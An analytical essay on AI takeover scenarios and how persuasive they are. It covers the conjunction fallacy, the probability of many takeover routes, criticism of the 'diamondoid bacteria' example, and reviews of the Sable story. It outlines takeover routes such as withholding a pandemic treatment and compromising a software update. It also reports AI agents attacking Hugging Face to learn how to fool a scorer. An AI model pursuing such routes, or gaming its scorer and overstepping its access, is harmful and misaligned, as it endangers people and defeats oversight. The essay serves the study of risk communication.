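Adding a detail to a story can never make the whole story more likely, because two things cannot both happen more often than either one does. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the more detailed story more likely, which they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. About 85 percent of the students they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

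Some of those students may have assumed that "bank teller" meant one who was not a feminist. This explanation works less well for another experiment, in which professional forecasters each saw only one version of a question. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations that year, and they gave higher figures. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe.

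Yudkowsky discussed these experiments in a 2007 essay, "Burdensome Details". He advised readers to feel each added detail as a burden and to ask how the storyteller could know it. One of his examples was a story about nanotechnological warfare in which China refuses to obey an arms control agreement. He asked how anyone knew it would be China.

A reader could ask the same about *AGI Ruin*, where the replicators might join up into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jet stream. Yudkowsky can answer that he offers the story as a lower bound and does not expect those details to happen. That is a good answer to the charge of overconfidence, but readers may still believe the story because it is so specific or reject it because of the rockets.

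### Long chains and many routes

Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17 percent. Most people would probably guess higher, because each step sounds likely.

An AI could also have several plans. If there were ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten would fail is about 60 percent (0.95^10), which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one would work. So someone can think that each scenario they have heard is unlikely and still think that a takeover is fairly likely.

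However, the routes are not independent. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, for example in a nuclear power station. Near the top of their tree are six conditions, all of which have to hold:

- An AI that improves itself can become superintelligent.
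- Somebody builds such an AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, but their diagram shows why the 40 percent figure is too high. Hacking, disease and nanobots are different ways to win, but none of them leads to this kind of catastrophe if nobody builds the AI or if its goals are safe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the shared conditions hold, and that each route then has a 25 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the total is much lower:

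| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40% |
| All depend on the same 20% condition | 19% |
| All work or all fail together | 5% |

With the shared condition, the total could not exceed 20 percent even with a thousand routes. This explains some of the disagreement about how much scenarios matter. Someone who takes a hostile superintelligence for granted has already assumed the shared condition, and on these numbers would expect at least one route to work 94 percent of the time. Hearing about another kind of weapon will hardly change the mind of someone who doubts that condition.

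People who want to dismiss the danger can also multiply probabilities. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) describes what he considers a reasonable case against worrying now, which is that smarter-than-human AI may take a long time to arrive, to spread through the economy, and to overcome the advantages people start with, so the danger could be a century away. Alexander thinks it is hard to choose numbers that leave less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the worst outcome within a decade. He doesn't show the calculation, and someone who gave three steps a 30 percent chance each would get under 3 percent. But he is right that a few moderately doubtful steps do not make a danger negligible, since five steps at 60 percent each still leave a chance of about 8 percent.

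### The history of "diamondoid bacteria"

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is much newer than the scenario. titotal traced it to a tweet from 15 September 2021 and found no use of it in the scientific literature. Nearly every other use online came from Yudkowsky or someone quoting him. A commenter found a version of the scenario at least ten years old, in which Yudkowsky calls it "the concrete illustration I often use". That version ends with "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology" and does not mention bacteria.

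titotal thought that coining the phrase was unwise because it sounds like an established scientific term. Someone who looks it up and finds nothing will probably assume that the whole idea is made up. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also found that it sounded unreal, along with whirling knives and endless references to paperclips, but he thought that things which sound unreal might still happen.

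Carlsmith's response is the better one. An odd name is not evidence about chemistry, and AI risk does not depend on this one technology. Yudkowsky also invented less than some critics supposed. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum credited him with the idea of solar-powered replicators made from elements in the air, then withdrew the claim after someone pointed to Freitas's 2000 paper.

Yudkowsky's replacement, "covalently bonded" bacteria, upset a different group of experts because it implies that ordinary bacteria lack covalent bonds. In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal estimated that about 90 percent of the bonds in a typical folded sheet of protein are covalent. Some proteins also have extra covalent bonds that hold the folds in place.

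Yudkowsky replied that this was not what he had meant. He considers his full argument about why evolution settled for weak folds "more abstract and harder to understand", so he first tells new audiences that something like static cling holds proteins together. He thinks people who have never heard this cannot see why anyone would expect machines to improve on bacteria.

A chemistry student would notice that this simplification is wrong. titotal argues that such mistakes act as a "gullibility filter", driving away people who know the subject or check the claims and keeping those who believe anything that sounds scientific. This is plausible, although titotal has no figures on who stopped listening. The filter would be particularly harmful for this argument, because chemists are best able to judge whether the machines would work.

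### The case for duller examples

Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries prefer scenarios without nanotechnology. One commenter gave sceptics a scenario in which the AI controls medicine that can hold off a pandemic disease but not cure it. The AI gives the medicine to a small workforce, who maintain its hardware and build it new factories while everyone else dies. The commenter had tried this scenario on fewer than ten people, and it seemed to convince them more than nanobots did. A reply to MIRI's 2014 request had already suggested a disease whose treatment the AI would give only to those who submitted, and the Sable story relies on a similar dependence.

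Yudkowsky worried that a pandemic scenario would remind people of Hollywood films in which humans defeat the disease and hunt down the AI in its hidden cave. He wanted them to understand that "in real life you just fall over dead". Another commenter replied that if people think of a defence against one ordinary scenario, the speaker can offer another. The commenter thought this was a smaller problem than people deciding that the main scenario is far-fetched and would not survive an expert's scrutiny.

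They also argued about what would happen after the pandemic. Yudkowsky said that a moderately smart AI controlling existing robots could not rebuild a collapsed economy, while a single well-directed algae cell could. But he would expect a superintelligence to manage it with existing robots. If so, a pandemic followed by robots would also illustrate his lower bound, including the upkeep, and he would need nanotechnology mainly to show how badly people would be outmatched. His expectation is doubtful given today's robots, though no more so than a nanofactory.

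Duller examples also have problems. The 2014 request produced plenty of them, and the most detailed was a commenter's chain of computer break-ins. An AI uses a known security flaw to enter some computers and searches them for passwords and the keys that companies use to sign software. One computer belongs to a developer at a large software company, so the AI can send out an update that gives it control of every machine that installs the update. The agents that attacked Hugging Face twelve years later also collected login details, so the early steps no longer seem far-fetched. But the chain ends with the AI operating factory robots, and the commenter did not explain how it would get enough of them.

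Another reply was a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any clerk with a slide rule. In reality, people got spreadsheets that do the arithmetic for them. The parody is a fair criticism of many scenarios, dull or vivid, because they give a new technology only to the AI. Christiano's argument that people would have weaker AIs first makes a similar point.

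Telling several stories reduces the danger that people will prepare for only one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows*, a set of scenarios about molecular manufacturing, includes a note that the scenarios are "not predictions" and that their real value comes from comparing them. A policy that looks sound in one scenario may be dangerous in another. For example, someone who had read only about a stolen AI might want to confine the technology to one well-guarded company, but in *AI 2027* the danger comes from a company like that.

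### What reviewers made of the Sable story

The Sable scenario is the best-known recent example and takes up one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book's online supplement that they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They don't claim it is the most likely course of events, but several reviewers judged it partly by how likely it seemed.

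Alexander recommended the book but called the story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He disliked the AI's sudden improvement when it runs on more machines, which he saw as an extra assumption that turned a gradual danger into an abrupt one. He thought each twist, from stolen cryptocurrency to AI boyfriends, gave readers another chance to decide that the story sounded crazy. He preferred *AI 2027*, in which people hand over the economy to AI because it makes business sense, but he had worked on that scenario himself.

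One reader replied that *AI 2027* would sound just as strange if it filled in the details. Yudkowsky and Soares also had a harder task, because they wanted to show that an AI could win even if people did not simply give it power, which requires more obstacles and therefore more drama. Another reader agreed with Alexander that the Sable story was too abrupt, because a real company would probably try a weak version of the new method first, and rival AIs would act at some point. This reader guessed that the Sable story was in the most abrupt 15 percent of possible futures, and *AI 2027* in the most abrupt 35 percent.

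The video version by AI in Context partly tests Alexander's complaint, because it leaves out the AI's special ability to use more machines. The plot still works, so the sudden improvement was not essential to it. "Burdensome Details" implies that the simpler version is also more likely to be true.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk*, disagreed with people who recommended the book because it draws attention to AI risk. "Details matter", she wrote, since slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares propose strict international monitoring of even small collections of chips. She thinks this makes sense only if the danger is a single AI that improves very suddenly and that no other system can keep in check. The book's Sable story depends on such a jump, but she found only two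 sentences about it in the introduction and no real defence of it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a jump, but she was not convinced.

Collier's objection is the most serious because it concerns how the story is used as well as its style. A lower bound can still hold if any particular detail is wrong. But if readers support a policy because of the story, the details that justify the policy need their own evidence. She also noticed that the printed story still includes "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond".

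In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers parables and fiction instead of evidence and makes no testable predictions. They have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They mainly dispute the claim that AIs will have alien motives, which no story about methods could settle. They accepted that AIs might cheat to get better scores, because existing AIs already did. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool a scorer. The attack is evidence that such cheating can become dangerous, but it fits the paper's view of AI motives about as well as Yudkowsky's.

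Reviewers also disagreed about how well the book would work for general readers. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and called the argument urgent but poorly developed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, liked the book far more than he expected. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the first two parts, which include the story, the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. However, he thought they left out critical counterarguments.

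### What persuades the public

These reviewers were mostly guessing how other people would react, and there is little evidence to test their guesses. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments did not test which account of an AI catastrophe raises the most concern.

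No published experiment seems to have compared nanobot examples with software-first ones. The closest evidence is the commenter's conversations with fewer than ten people, which had no control group. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people changed their minds more in conversations with more factual claims. This indirectly suggests that details persuade people, but those conversations were about British policy.

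In a proper test, participants would all read the same argument but with different examples, and would report their views again after a few months. Some should be chemists and computer security specialists, since titotal's filter implies that experts will react badly to mistakes in their own field. Participants should also report what they think the writer is claiming, because someone who comes away expecting diamond bacteria may be more worried than before but has mistaken a lower bound for a forecast.
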